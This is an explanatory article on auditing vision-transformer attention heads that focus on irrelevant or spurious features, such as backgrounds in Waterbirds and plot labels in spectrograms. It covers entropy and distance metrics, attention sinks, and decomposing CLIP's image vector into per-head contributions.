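# Finding attention heads that focus on irrelevant features, and using them to make a model more robust

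## Attention heads, irrelevant features and robustness

An attention head is one of the parallel units inside each layer of a transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models and many image classifiers. Each head determines which parts of the input it reads and copies information from them to other places in the network. Researchers can draw a head's attention as a map over the input, and some of these maps look wrong. For example, a head in a bird classifier may put most of its attention on the lake behind the bird. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks, therefore often propose finding the heads that attend to irrelevant features, treating them as flaws in what the model learned, and correcting them so that the model performs better on new data.

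### How a transformer reads an image

A transformer works on a list of tokens, each of which is a vector of numbers. In a language model, a token stands for a word or part of one. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) applied this design to images by cutting each image into square patches. An image of 224 by 224 pixels gives 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. The paper's network, the vision transformer, multiplies the pixel values of each patch by a learned matrix to get a vector of fixed width D, then adds a learned position vector that indicates where the patch was in the image.

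It also puts one extra token at the front of the list, the CLS token (short for "class"), which doesn't represent any part of the image. This token starts out the same for every image, so information about a particular image can reach it only through the attention heads. The model uses the token's final state for the prediction. In ViT-Base, the smallest of the three models in the paper, D is 768 and there are 12 layers of 12 heads, or 144 heads in total.

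A single head multiplies the token vectors x by three learned matrices to get queries Q = xW_Q, keys K = xW_K and values V = xW_V. Its output is

head(x) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

where d is the width of the query and key vectors, 64 in ViT-Base. The product QKᵀ holds one score for every pair of tokens, high where the query of one matches the key of the other, and the division by √d keeps the scores from growing with the width of the vectors. Softmax then turns each row of scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. These are the attention weights: the share of the head's reading that goes to each token.

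Suppose the CLS token scores 2 against a patch of water, 1 against a patch of wing and 0 against itself, leaving aside all other tokens. Softmax raises e to each score and divides by the total, which gives weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The head's output for the CLS token is then 0.67 times the value vector of the water patch, plus 0.24 times that of the wing patch, plus 0.09 times the CLS token's own. An attention map shows the weight of 0.67 but not the value vector. If the water patch's value vector is close to zero, the head copies almost nothing from that patch, even if the map is bright there.

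The 12 heads of a layer run in parallel. The layer joins their outputs end to end and multiplies the result by an output matrix W_O. This is the same as cutting W_O into 12 blocks, multiplying each head's output hᵢ by its block Wᵢ, and adding up h₁W₁ + h₂W₂ + … + h₁₂W₁₂, so every head makes a separate contribution of width D. The layer adds this sum to each token's existing vector. A small feed-forward network, the MLP, then processes each token separately and adds its output to that token's vector.

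Interpretability researchers call this running total the residual stream. At the end, the CLS token holds its starting vector plus 144 head contributions and 12 MLP contributions (leaving aside constant terms and a final rescaling), so we can ask what a single head contributed to the prediction. But later layers also take the running total as input, so a head in layer 3 affects the prediction both directly, through its own term in the sum, and indirectly, through its effect on layers 4 to 12. By the middle of the network, the vector at a water patch also holds information that earlier heads copied from elsewhere, so "this head looks at the water" is strictly a statement about which position in the image the head attends to.

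An ordinary classifier multiplies the final CLS state by a learned matrix to get one score per class, and predicts the class with the highest score. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, has no fixed list of classes. It consists of an image network and a text network, which OpenAI trained together on images and captions from the web so that an image and its caption get similar vectors. To sort bird photographs, a user writes one description per class, such as "a photo of a landbird" and "a photo of a waterbird", and the text network turns each description into a vector t. The image network turns the photograph into a vector v. CLIP predicts the class whose t has the highest cosine similarity with v, defined as v·t/(‖v‖‖t‖).

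In the versions of CLIP built on a vision transformer, the image vector v is a linear projection of the final CLS state. The sum over heads therefore carries over to v, and each head's term moves v towards one sentence or another. The user does no training on bird pictures, so if a lake moves v towards "waterbird", CLIP must have learned that association from the web data.

### Core, irrelevant and spurious features

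A core feature is a property of the input that defines the label, such as the bird in a picture of a bird. An irrelevant feature does not define the label, though it may correlate with it. A spurious feature is an irrelevant feature that correlates with the label in the training data, so a model can use it to predict labels there. For example, in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, most pictures of the tench, a type of fish, show a fisherman holding it (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022, *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*).

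People often confuse irrelevant features with spurious ones, which leads to many mistakes. If every plot in a training set has the same axis labels, the labels carry no information about the answer, and a model gains nothing by using them. The coloured stickers in ISIC, a collection of skin photographs for cancer detection, also have nothing to do with the answer, but they are correlated with it. *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2025) reports stickers in 5,526 of the 11,840 benign training images and in none of the 1,571 malignant ones, so the presence of a sticker perfectly predicts "benign" in this training set.

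Irrelevant features also occur in text. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) discusses a task in which a model must judge whether one sentence contradicts another. Crowdworkers wrote the training sentences, and they tended to use words like "never" and "nobody" when writing contradictions. A model can therefore score well by detecting negation words but fail on contradictions without them.

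About six months later, *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, a follow-up by Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), showed the distinction in a small simulation. Each example has a label y and a spurious attribute a, both either 1 or −1. The researchers drew the core part of the input from a normal distribution centred on y and the spurious part from one centred on a, and they gave the core part a hundred times the variance. When a equalled y in 90% of the training examples, large models relied on the spurious part and memorised the exceptions, so their error on the worst group of test examples was around 55%. When a equalled y only half the time, the harm from using large models disappeared. The same feature can therefore be spurious in one dataset and merely irrelevant in another, so we can't tell which it is from the feature alone.

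### Waterbirds and worst-group accuracy

The standard test bed for this work is Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa and colleagues built for their 2019 paper by cutting birds out of one photograph collection and pasting them onto backgrounds from another. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear against water and 95% of the landbirds against land. In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds, so the background doesn't help identify the bird. A change between the training data and later data is called a distribution shift, and here the shift is that the correlation between bird and background disappears.

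| Group | Training images | Share of training set | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 2,255 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% | 2,255 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% | 642 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 642 |

The original paper reports 4,795 training images in total and 56 in the smallest group, waterbirds on land. *ExMap* (2024), a paper on grouping images by their explanation heatmaps, lists all four group counts, which agree with both figures. Some later papers attach the counts to the wrong birds, including one by Kirichenko and colleagues and *Learning Diverse Features in Vision Transformers for Improved Generalization* by Nicolicioiu, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2023), whose appendix lists the 3,498 images as waterbirds on water.

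Worst-group accuracy is a model's lowest accuracy on any combination of label and spurious feature. Waterbirds has four such combinations. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, an older type of image network without attention heads, and got 97.3% accuracy on average and 60.0% on the worst group. The same network classified the training images correctly in every group, so the problem was not visible in its training accuracy. When they stopped after one pass through the training data, average accuracy was still 93.8%, but worst-group accuracy was 6.7%.

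The 2019 paper weights each group's test accuracy by that group's share of the training set. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the training set, so a model could misclassify all of them and still have an average accuracy of 98.8%.

Vision transformers have the same weakness, and how severe it is depends heavily on their pretraining. In *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Spurious Correlations?*, Ghosal, Ming and Li (2022) fine-tuned two models with identical architecture on Waterbirds. ViT-B/16, pretrained on the large ImageNet-21k dataset, reached 96.8% average accuracy and 89.3% accuracy on the worst group. DeiT-B/16 reached only 85.9% and 44.6% after pretraining on the 1.3 million images of ImageNet-1k, with different image augmentations.

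They also made 11,788 pairs of images, each showing the same bird on a water background and on a land background, and measured how often a correct prediction stayed correct when the background changed. ViT-B/16 scored 93.9% and DeiT-B/16 scored 71.9%. Both models have the same number and layout of heads, so the difference comes from their training.

Figures from different papers are not always directly comparable. Le and colleagues report 87% average accuracy and 65% worst-group accuracy for a ViT-B/16 pretrained on ImageNet-1k. Their DeiT model reaches 66% on the worst group, at least 20 points above the DeiT result of Ghosal and colleagues. Their average is unweighted over the balanced test set, where waterbirds on land count for 11% instead of 1.2%, so it is not comparable with the 97.3% in the original paper.

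Small gains in worst-group accuracy may also be due to chance. Sagawa and colleagues give a standard deviation of 1.9 points for a worst-group accuracy of 63.7%, counting only the sampling error from the limited size of the test group. The same calculation gives about 4 points for the validation set, which researchers use to choose between versions of a model, because it has only 133 waterbirds on land.

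A model can have low worst-group accuracy even if it has learned what a waterbird looks like. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on data with the usual 95% correlation and measured 73.8% accuracy on the worst group. When they replaced the test backgrounds with plain grey, the same model reached 93.7%. Even a model that had never seen a bird on the "wrong" background rose from 38.4% to 94%. Both models had learned the core feature, but the background had too much influence on their predictions. Repairing a model may therefore only require changing how much it relies on each of the features it has already learned.

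### The proposal and its three claims

*Mechanistic Interpretability of Fine-Tuned Vision Transformers on Distorted Images* (Bahador, 2025) proposes looking for attention heads that rely on spurious cues, such as background textures. By "analyzing which heads focus on irrelevant features", researchers can "pinpoint weaknesses in the model's learning process" and make the model more robust. They can then remove heads that add to unwanted biases and keep those that perform well. To test a head, they use ablation, replacing its output with zero, its average or its value on another input to see what changes.

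The wording treats spurious cues and irrelevant features as the same thing, and it infers what is wrong with the model directly from where a head attends. It combines three claims: that the head attends to the irrelevant part of the input, that the information it takes from there affects the model's decision, and that changing the head improves results under distribution shift. Each claim can be true even if the next is false.

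Attention weights and a mask of the background patches are enough to show that a head attends to the background. A head found to do this is called a flagged head. Its attention pattern makes it suspicious, but its effect on the output is still untested.

Whether the background affects the decision depends on the rest of the equation. The value vectors at the water patches may be tiny, the head's block of W_O may write in a direction that doesn't affect the class scores, or later layers may cancel the head's contribution. To find out, researchers have to measure what the head adds to the scores or ablate it. A head is a spurious head if researchers have shown that it carries a spurious feature into the decision, and a target head if they have shown that it carries core features into the decision. A single head can be both, since the same weighted sum can combine water and wing patches.

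Testing the claim about robustness requires comparing worst-group accuracy before and after the repair, on data where the correlation has changed. Removing a head that does attend to a spurious feature, such as the lake behind a bird, may still achieve little if other heads attend to the same lake, and it may do damage if the head also carried information about the bird. The case for removal is weaker still when a feature is irrelevant but not spurious. If the axis labels look the same in training and afterwards, they cannot account for a drop in accuracy between the two, so removing the head that attends to them does not fix the cause. Bahador's experiment, on plots of sound frequencies with titles and colour bars around them, reports attention maps and the change in error after ablation, but no test on shifted data. It can therefore support the claim that a head attends to irrelevant features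 and, in part, the claim that the head affects the model's decisions, but the gain in robustness remains a conjecture.

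## Measuring where each head looks

To find heads that attend to the background, an auditor extracts the attention weights, chooses which token's attention to examine, combines the results across many images and gives each head a score. The choices made in these steps can change whether a head looks suspicious.

### From raw weights to one map per head

For an image with 196 patches and a CLS token, each head produces a 197 by 197 grid of attention weights. Row i shows how much token i attends to each token. Across all its heads, ViT-Base produces about 5.6 million weights per image. The auditor has to reduce each head's grid to a map with one number per patch.

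One option is to keep only the CLS row, which shows where the CLS token reads. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (Muhumuza and Kalenzi, 2026) did this when auditing a ViT-Base on chest X-rays. Another is to average the rows of the 196 patches, which shows where the patches read from each other. The right choice depends on how the model makes its prediction. *Inhibited Self-Attention* (van der Wal, Strisciuglio and Azzopardi, 2026) trained vision transformers that predict from the average of the final patch states, so the patch rows matter directly in those models. In a model that predicts from the CLS token, what a patch reads matters only if the CLS token reads that patch in a later layer, so what patches read in the last layer has no effect on the prediction.

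Averaging over patches can also hide a pattern. If every patch attends only to itself, each row has all its weight in one place, but the average of the rows is uniform. *Growing to See* (2026) measures this separately, using the normalised mutual information between the attending patch and the patch it attends to, which is zero when all patches attend to the same places.

An auditor who drops the CLS column also has to rescale the remaining weights to sum to 1, as Santiago Toledo and Martínez (2026) do in *Inducing Spatial Locality in Vision Transformers through the Training Protocol*. Suppose the CLS token gives 0.6 of its attention to itself and spreads the other 0.4 evenly over the patches. The entropy of the patch weights, which measures how spread out they are, is 5.28 with rescaling and 2.48 without it. Muhumuza and Kalenzi count a head as focused if its entropy is below 3.0, and their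 formula doesn't rescale, so they would count this head as focused even though it attends evenly to every patch.

The order of averaging also matters. *Training Vision Transformers to Focus* (2026) reports both the average of the heads' entropies and the entropy of their averaged attention for the same model. With the paper's training method, the average head entropy is lower than in the original model, but the entropy of the averaged attention is high, because each head concentrates on a small area and different heads cover different areas.

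The same thing happens when maps are averaged across images. A head that always attends to the bird's beak has a sharp map for every photograph, but its average map is blurred because the beak is in a different place each time. A head that always attends to the top-left corner keeps a sharp average map. Averaging maps before scoring them therefore makes heads that follow the object look less focused than heads tied to a fixed position. It is safer to score each image first and then look at both the mean and the spread of the scores, because a head can behave differently from image to image. The head that Muhumuza and Kalenzi flagged attended to the corner in only 123 of 200 X-rays.

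### Four scores for a head

Let aⱼ be the rescaled weight on patch j, with N patches in total. The entropy of the map is

H = −Σⱼ aⱼ ln aⱼ

measured in nats, the unit that goes with the natural logarithm. It is 0 if one patch gets all the attention, and ln 196 = 5.28 if all 196 patches get the same. Now suppose one patch gets 0.35 and the other 195 share the remaining 0.65 evenly, which is 0.0033 each. The first patch contributes −0.35 × ln 0.35 = 0.367 and the others contribute 3.707 together, so H is about 4.07.

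The entropy falls by less than a quarter, even though the patch gets almost 70 times its even share of 0.0051. Auditors therefore also record the largest single-patch weight, max aⱼ, which rises from 0.005 to 0.35 in this example. In the chest X-ray audit, three heads had nearly the same entropy, between 2.88 and 2.97 nats, but one had a largest weight of 0.346 and the other two had about 0.09.

Neither score depends on where the patches are. Attention distance does. Santiago Toledo and Martínez define it as

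D = (1/N) Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢⱼ dᵢⱼ / d_max

where aᵢⱼ is the weight with which patch i reads patch j, dᵢⱼ is the distance between them on the patch grid, and d_max is the diagonal of the grid. D is 0 if every patch reads only itself, and about 0.40 for even attention on a 14 by 14 grid. The CLS token has no place on the grid, so these two researchers leave it out. Muhumuza and Kalenzi, who use the CLS row, interpret their distance as remoteness from the centre of the image, so their values are not comparable.

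Entropy and distance work best together. A head with low entropy may attend to one neighbouring patch or one patch at the far end of the image, and only distance distinguishes the two. Neither measure has a universal cut-off, because both depend on how the model was trained. Santiago Toledo and Martínez trained the same small vision transformer with two recipes on CIFAR-100, a collection of tiny photographs in 100 classes. The lowest attention distance was 0.316 with the basic recipe and 0.008 with the modern one. They traced the difference to CutMix, a technique that pastes a rectangle from one training image into another. The minimum was at most 0.024 in every run with CutMix and at least 0.210 in every run without it.

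To find out whether a head attends to something irrelevant, the auditor also needs a mask that marks the relevant region. Let S be the total weight inside the mask, n_in the number of patches inside it and n_out the number outside. The ratio of average attention inside to average attention outside is

R = (S / n_in) / ((1 − S) / n_out)

Suppose a bird covers 40 of the 196 patches and a head puts 30% of its attention on the bird. The head favours the bird, because attention spread evenly over the patches would put only about 20% there. R is 1.67, which means the average bird patch gets 1.67 times as much attention as the average background patch. Classifying the head by its total attention would wrongly make it a background head, since the other 70% goes to the background.

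The ratio can also be misleading when both regions get very little attention. Muhumuza and Kalenzi call a head's behaviour on an image spurious if the nine patches in the top-left corner get, on average, more than twice as much attention as the 36 patches in the centre. A head that gives 0.002 to each corner patch and 0.0005 to each central patch has a ratio of 4 and meets this definition, although both regions get less attention than they would if it were spread evenly over all patches. Reporting S next to R avoids this problem.

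van der Wal and colleagues use S alone, under the name Attention-on-Objects. They compute it pixel by pixel on an enlarged map, and then again after discarding all values below a given percentage of the maximum. Their maps combine attention with gradients across the whole network, so the score describes a model and not a single head. They used it to compare an ordinary vision transformer with one whose attention mechanism they had modified to suppress irrelevant patches. When only the strongest attention counted, the modified model placed over 25 percentage points more of it on the object. Its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 83.8%, against 81.6% for the ordinary model. A large change in where a model attends can thus go with a small change in robustness.

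### The spectrogram study

Bahador labelled heads by looking at their attention maps. The model's input images are spectrograms, which plot frequency against time, and each contains a chirp, a signal whose frequency rises or falls steadily. A companion paper, *Chirp Localization via Fine-Tuned Transformer Model* (Bahador and Lankarany, 2025), describes the data and training, and explains that chirps matter in medicine because they appear in brain recordings during epileptic seizures.

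The dataset has 100,000 synthetic images of chirps with different lengths, positions and shapes, and varying amounts of noise. The plots also contain titles, axis labels and colour bars. The model is a pretrained vision transformer with 12 layers of 12 heads, and a small network uses its final CLS state to predict the chirp's start time, start frequency and end frequency. The researchers fine-tuned it with LoRA, which keeps the original weights and learns a small correction to some of them, here the query and value matrices. They trained on a random 80% of the images and tested on the rest. Predicted and true start times had a correlation of 0.984.

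To make the maps, Bahador removed the CLS token from each head's grid, averaged the weights over patches, and stretched the result so that the smallest value became 0 and the largest 1. She then laid the maps over the images and labelled the heads by inspection. Some heads in layers 4 and 6 to 11 attended only to the chirp. Thirteen heads in the first four layers each attended to one specific thing other than the chirp:

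| Layer | What the heads attended to, according to Bahador |
|---|---|
| 1 | Head 1: axis labels, numbers and titles. Head 5: colour bar |
| 2 | Head 1: upper-left inner corner. Head 4: left edge. Head 5: top edge. Head 12: right edge |
| 3 | Head 4: top corner. Head 7: bottom outer left corner. Head 11: left inner corner |
| 4 | Heads 2 and 3: lower and upper parts of the colour bar. Head 5: bottom axis labels. Head 8: colour bar labels |

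For the ablation, Bahador set the query, key and value weights of one head at a time to zero and measured the change in mean squared error, the average squared difference between predictions and true values. In layers 1 to 3, the error rose by 0.11% on average, with a standard deviation of 0.09%. For deeper heads, such as those in layer 6, it rose by 0.34% on average, with a standard deviation of 0.02%.

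Both averages are increases, so the model did slightly worse without the heads. If the heads that attend to axis labels and colour bars were a weakness, removing them should have lowered the error. The increases are also tiny compared with the variation between rounds of training. In the companion paper, the test error ranged from 0.0347 to 0.0381 over the 15 rounds, a difference of almost 10%, while a rise of 0.34% would take an error of 0.0350 only to 0.0351. Bahador suggests that the early heads may matter little because other heads can compensate for them or because they detect simple features that the task hardly needs. The average for layers 1 to 3 doesn't show which explanation is right. It also covers 36 heads, only nine of which are in the table, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the suspicious ones.

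Training and test images also come from the same generator. A robustness test could have used the same chirps in plots without titles, or with the colour bar on the other side.

The maps also leave out the CLS token's attention, even though the prediction comes from that token. This matters most for head 12 in layer 12, the paper's main example of an unfocused head, whose map covers several irrelevant regions. Layer 12 is the last layer, so the attention shown in that map doesn't affect the prediction. Stretching the maps can also make nearly even attention look uneven. If a head's weights range only from 0.0050 to 0.0052, its stretched map still runs from black to white.

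If the title is always in the same place, inspection also can't distinguish a head that recognises text from one that reads a fixed position. An auditor would have to move or erase the text to tell them apart, as Muhumuza and Kalenzi did by painting over the annotations on their X-rays. And because the model was pretrained on other images, the text and edge detectors may have formed before it was fine-tuned to locate chirps. Bahador doesn't compare the maps with those from the model before fine-tuning, so the maps can't show that something went wrong during fine-tuning.

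The edge detectors may be useful. In the companion paper's generator, the chirp's horizontal position is its start time as a fraction of the total duration, and its vertical position depends on frequency as a fraction of the maximum. To recover these fractions from an image, a model needs the chirp's position relative to the plot's frame, which heads that find the left edge, the top edge and the inner corners could provide. Bahador's experiments don't test this idea.

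*How Vision Transformers Represent Position* by Mannes, Maturi and colleagues (2026) provides some evidence on both sides. They studied models with rotary position encoding, which gives attention heads only the offsets between patches. At an early layer, they could read a patch's row or column with 95 to 100% accuracy if it was at the image border, but only 14 to 56% if it was in the interior. They concluded that these models get absolute positions from the edge of the image. Models that add a position vector to each patch at the input, as Bahador's does, have less need for this. In one such model, the researchers could recover a patch's exact position 99.7% of the time near the start of the network, but only 22.9% after removing about 20 internal features that encode rows and columns.

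So Bahador's model already had a source of coordinates. Those coordinates are enough, and the edge heads are redundant, if the plot frame is in the same place in every image, but the model needs to find the frame if it moves. Attention to the colour bar is harder to justify in this way because none of the three labels depends on signal intensity.

### Is attention an explanation?

Language model researchers long argued about whether attention weights explain a prediction. The argument started with a 2019 paper by Jain and Wallace, which Mondal and Jagtap (2026) describe in *In Transformer We Trust?*. Jain and Wallace first compared attention weights with gradient-based measures of how much each word affects the output, and found that the two often disagreed. They then searched for alternative weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but barely changed the prediction. They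 found such weights for many inputs, and concluded that the original weights could not be the explanation of the prediction.

Alternative attention weights are easy to find because a head has many more weights than its output has numbers. In ViT-Base, a head's output for the CLS token is a weighted sum of 197 value vectors with 64 numbers each. A change to the weights leaves the output the same if it satisfies 64 equations, one for each number, plus one that keeps the weights' total at 1. With 197 weights and 65 equations, the weights can change in at least 132 independent directions without affecting the output. Softmax weights are always above zero, so small steps in all these directions are possible.

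Wiegreffe and Pinter replied, also in 2019, that such results don't rule out attention as an explanation. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, describe the reply as separating plausibility from faithfulness. An explanation is plausible if it makes sense to people, and faithful if it correctly predicts the effect of changing the model or its input. Attention maps can be plausible without being faithful. For example, "text detector" is a plausible description of a head whose map is bright over the axis labels. It would be faithful if, for example, erasing the text changed the head's output and ablating the head changed how the model responds to text.

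The reply is persuasive because the weights that Jain and Wallace constructed are not ones the model would produce for that input. A weight can be a real part of how the model reached its answer even if other weights would have led to the same answer. Attention maps are therefore a reasonable way to choose which heads to test in an audit. For example, *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) studied a transformer for data tables and found low attention entropy in the same layers where interventions suggested selective processing by one head.

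Most early studies used models that classify text, but *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) studies models that generate it, including GPT-2 and two versions of Meta's LLaMA 3.2. It first verifies that an intervention has moved 16 to 24% of the attention, then checks whether the model's behaviour changes as predicted. Without the first check, a null result could mean that the intervention had failed to move the attention. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) discusses combining attention with other evidence. One earlier method it describes, Grad-SAM, sets negative gradients to zero and multiplies each attention weight by its gradient. The gradient measures how strongly the output responds to a small change in that weight, so a large weight that the output doesn't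 respond to disappears from the resulting attention map.

### Attention sinks and registers

Some tokens, called attention sinks, attract a lot of attention from almost everywhere, regardless of what the input is about. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, reports that in LLaMA and other common language models the first token gets the most attention in 98% of heads. In vision transformers, sinks often form on background patches with little content, such as plain sky, which is a problem for anyone looking for heads that attend to the background.

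A common explanation is that a head's attention weights have to add up to 1 even when no token is relevant. The attention then goes to a token whose value vector is close to zero, where it has little effect on the head's output.

But some sinks do carry information. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two mechanisms that look the same on an attention map. In a NOP, named after the "no operation" instruction in computing, the sink's value vector is tiny, so attending to it effectively switches the head off. In a broadcast, the sink has a value vector of normal size, and the head copies it to many tokens at once.

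They also derive a bound for the first case, which shows that if a head attends almost entirely to one patch and its output is nearly zero, that patch's value vector must be small. If a head puts at least 1 − ε of its attention on the sink, its output has length at most δ, and no value vector is longer than V, then the sink's value vector has length at most (δ + εV)/(1 − ε). With 95% of the attention on the sink, an output length of at most 0.1, and V = 1, the bound is about 0.16.

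Fesser and colleagues found both types in DINOv2, Meta's family of image models trained without labels. In the largest version, one group of sinks, mostly in the early and middle layers, had value vectors less than 0.2 times the normal length. Another group, in deeper layers, had value vectors of normal length and added nearly the same vector to all tokens. Sinks were also concentrated in certain heads. In a smaller version, some heads had a sink on nearly 80% of inputs, while neighboring heads never did. An audit that ranks heads by their largest single-patch weight would put many of the heads that often have sinks at the top.

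Sinks can reverse the result of an audit. Suppose the head that gives 30% of its attention to the bird gives 50% to a single sink patch in the sky and 20% to the rest of the background. If the sink's value vector is close to zero, the attention it receives has almost no effect. Excluding the sink patch raises the bird's share from 30% to 60% and R from 1.67 to 5.8, which shows that the head reads mostly from the bird.

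An auditor has to identify sinks before excluding them, and papers use different tests. Su and colleagues give a formula that counts a token as a sink if the total attention it receives is more than τ times the average over all tokens, and mention τ = 1000 as a value from earlier work. Each token gives out a total attention of 1, so the average received is also 1. In an image with 197 tokens, a token can receive at most 197, so no patch could meet this threshold. *Artifacts and Attention Sinks* (2025) counts a patch as a sink if the CLS token, on average, attends to it at least as much as to itself. This test works for images of any size. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026) instead marks patches in CLIP's image network whose final vector is longer than 75. *Artifacts and Attention Sinks* reports that some tokens with extremely large vectors fail the attention test, so these two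 tests don't always pick the same patches.

Leaving out a sink is safe only if its value vector is small. Earlier layers may have copied information about the whole image, including the bird, into a broadcast sink in the sky, in which case the sink's position in the image has little to do with its content.

Researchers have also tried to get rid of sinks on image patches. In 2024, Darcet and colleagues proposed registers, extra tokens that belong to no part of the image and can receive this attention instead. Their method requires retraining the model. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) avoids retraining by finding the neurons that create the unusually long patch vectors and editing their activations in the trained model. Registers make attention maps cleaner, but the underlying computation persists. In a DINOv2 model with registers, Fesser and colleagues found that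 the registers had taken over most of the sink attention and that both types of sink remained.

Redirecting a head's attention from a sink to the object can do harm. Suppose a head gives 0.9 of its attention to a sink with a value vector of zero and 0.1 to ordinary patches. Blocking the sink makes softmax scale the remaining weights up to a total of 1, so the head's output becomes ten times as large. Fesser and colleagues saw this kind of effect in pretrained models. Setting the value vector of a NOP sink to zero hardly changed the final patch states, but removing the attention to the sink disrupted them.

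In models that combine an image network with a language model, the redirected attention may not reach the object. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) reports that, in models with full attention, removing a sink from the image sent its attention back to a sink in the text. The attention maps changed, but the models' answers stayed nearly the same.

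## Measuring what each head adds to the model's decision

Attention maps can't show whether a flagged head matters, so an auditor also has to measure the head's output and whether it moves the prediction towards one class or another. This is fairly easy in CLIP because its image and text vectors share one space. *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2023) splits the image vector into one term per head and compares each term with sentences. Several later methods build on this work.

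### Splitting the image vector

The final CLS state is a running total, and CLIP multiplies it by a projection matrix P to get the image vector v. Multiplying the total by P is the same as multiplying each part and then adding, so

v = P z₀ + Σₗ P aₗ + Σₗ P mₗ

where z₀ is the CLS token's starting vector, aₗ is what the attention heads of layer l add to it, and mₗ is what the MLP of that layer adds.

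The attention term splits further, by head and by token. We can merge a head's value matrix and its block of the output matrix into one matrix, W. If head h in layer l gives token i, with the vector zᵢ, a weight α, the contribution of that token through that head is

c(i, l, h) = P α W zᵢ

The sum of these terms over all tokens is the contribution of one head, and the sum over all heads and layers is the contribution of one patch. Every term is a vector in the same space as the text vectors.

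This leaves out layer normalisation, which rescales vectors at two points. Before each attention layer, it rescales the token vectors that the heads read, so zᵢ stands for the rescaled vector. Before the projection P, it rescales the final CLS state, which is the whole sum. It subtracts the mean μ of the state's entries, divides by their standard deviation σ, multiplies by a learned vector γ and adds a learned vector β. Once the model has processed an image, μ and σ are known. Gandelsman and colleagues fold γ/σ into P and divide the leftover constant equally among the terms, so the sum remains exact for that image. The decomposition ignores the fact that removing a head would also change σ.

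The MLPs' direct contributions are separate terms. To see how much they matter, the researchers replaced them all with their averages over ImageNet's validation images in three models from OpenCLIP, an open-source version of CLIP. Zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, meaning accuracy without any training on the task, fell from 70.2% to 67.0% in ViT-B, from 75.3% to 74.1% in ViT-L and from 78.0% to 76.3% in ViT-H. Replacing the attention layers' contributions in the same way made little difference until the replacements reached the last four layers, so the researchers analysed only the heads in those layers, of which ViT-L has 64. *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) uses the same split and combines the MLP terms and the starting vector into one small remainder.

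The early layers and the MLPs may still be essential, because the researchers changed only what went directly into the final sum. Later layers still received the original outputs.

### From vectors to a share of the decision

Let t_w and t_l be the text vectors for "waterbird" and "landbird", both scaled to length 1, and let u = t_w − t_l. CLIP predicts "waterbird" if v has a higher cosine similarity with t_w than with t_l. Both similarities divide by the length of v, so this is the case when v·u is positive. Since v is a sum, v·u is a sum too, and each head's share of the decision is the dot product of its contribution and u. A positive share favours "waterbird" and a negative one favours "landbird".

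Suppose only three heads matter, and the model sees a waterbird first over land and then over water:

| | Waterbird over land | Waterbird over water |
|---|---|---|
| Bird head | +1.2 | +1.2 |
| Background head | −1.5 | +1.5 |
| Third head | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Total | −0.4 | +2.6 |
| Total without the background head | +1.1 | +1.1 |

Over land, the total is negative and the model wrongly predicts "landbird". Without the background head, the total is 1.1 and the prediction is correct. Over water, removing the head lowers the total from 2.6 to 1.1, and the prediction stays correct. If the bird were half hidden and the bird head added only 0.05, the total over water would fall from 1.45 to −0.05, and removing the background head would cause an error. So we should expect removing such a head to help where the background is misleading and to reduce accuracy somewhat where the background matches the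 bird.

The example also shows why an auditor shouldn't average a head's share over all images. The background head adds −1.5 over land and +1.5 over water, so its average over equal numbers of land and water images is zero, even though it decides the outcome on one of the two backgrounds.

The terms for single patches show which part of the image a share comes from. Almost all of the background head's −1.5 could come from the grass, even if its attention map were brightest at a sink in the sky. Gandelsman and colleagues tested patch contributions on 4,276 ImageNet pictures with outlined objects. Marking the patches that contributed most to the description of the correct class labelled 75.2% of pixels correctly as object or background, compared with 65.7% for raw attention. The test measures agreement with the object's outline, so a map that accurately showed a model relying on the lake would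 score badly. *TraceCLIP* (2026) compares the same patch terms directly with text to describe local image content.

### Describing a head in words with TextSpan

An auditor can't learn what a head responds to from its share of one decision. Gandelsman and colleagues wrote an algorithm, TextSpan, that describes a head by choosing sentences from a large pool. It looks for those whose vectors together account for as much as possible of the variation in the head's contributions across images.

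TextSpan first collects the head's contribution for many images and the text vector of every sentence in the pool, keeping only the part of each text vector that lies in the space the head writes to. It then takes the dot product of each sentence vector with every contribution and selects the sentence whose results vary most across images. Next, it removes that sentence's direction from the contributions and the remaining sentence vectors. It repeats these two steps until it has the desired number of sentences.

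The subtraction keeps TextSpan from choosing the same idea twice. For example, suppose a head's contributions on four images are (3, 1), (−3, 1), (3, −1) and (−3, −1), and the candidate sentences are "a beach" with vector (1, 0), "a sunny coast" with (0.8, 0.6) and "a photo at night" with (0, 1). The variances are 9, 6.12 and 1, so TextSpan selects "a beach" first. Ranking the sentences by these variances would put "a sunny coast" second. After the subtraction, however, the contributions differ only in their second number, and the vector for "a sunny coast" shrinks to (0, 0.6). Its variance is now 0.36, while that of "a photo at night" is still 1, so TextSpan selects "a photo at night" second.

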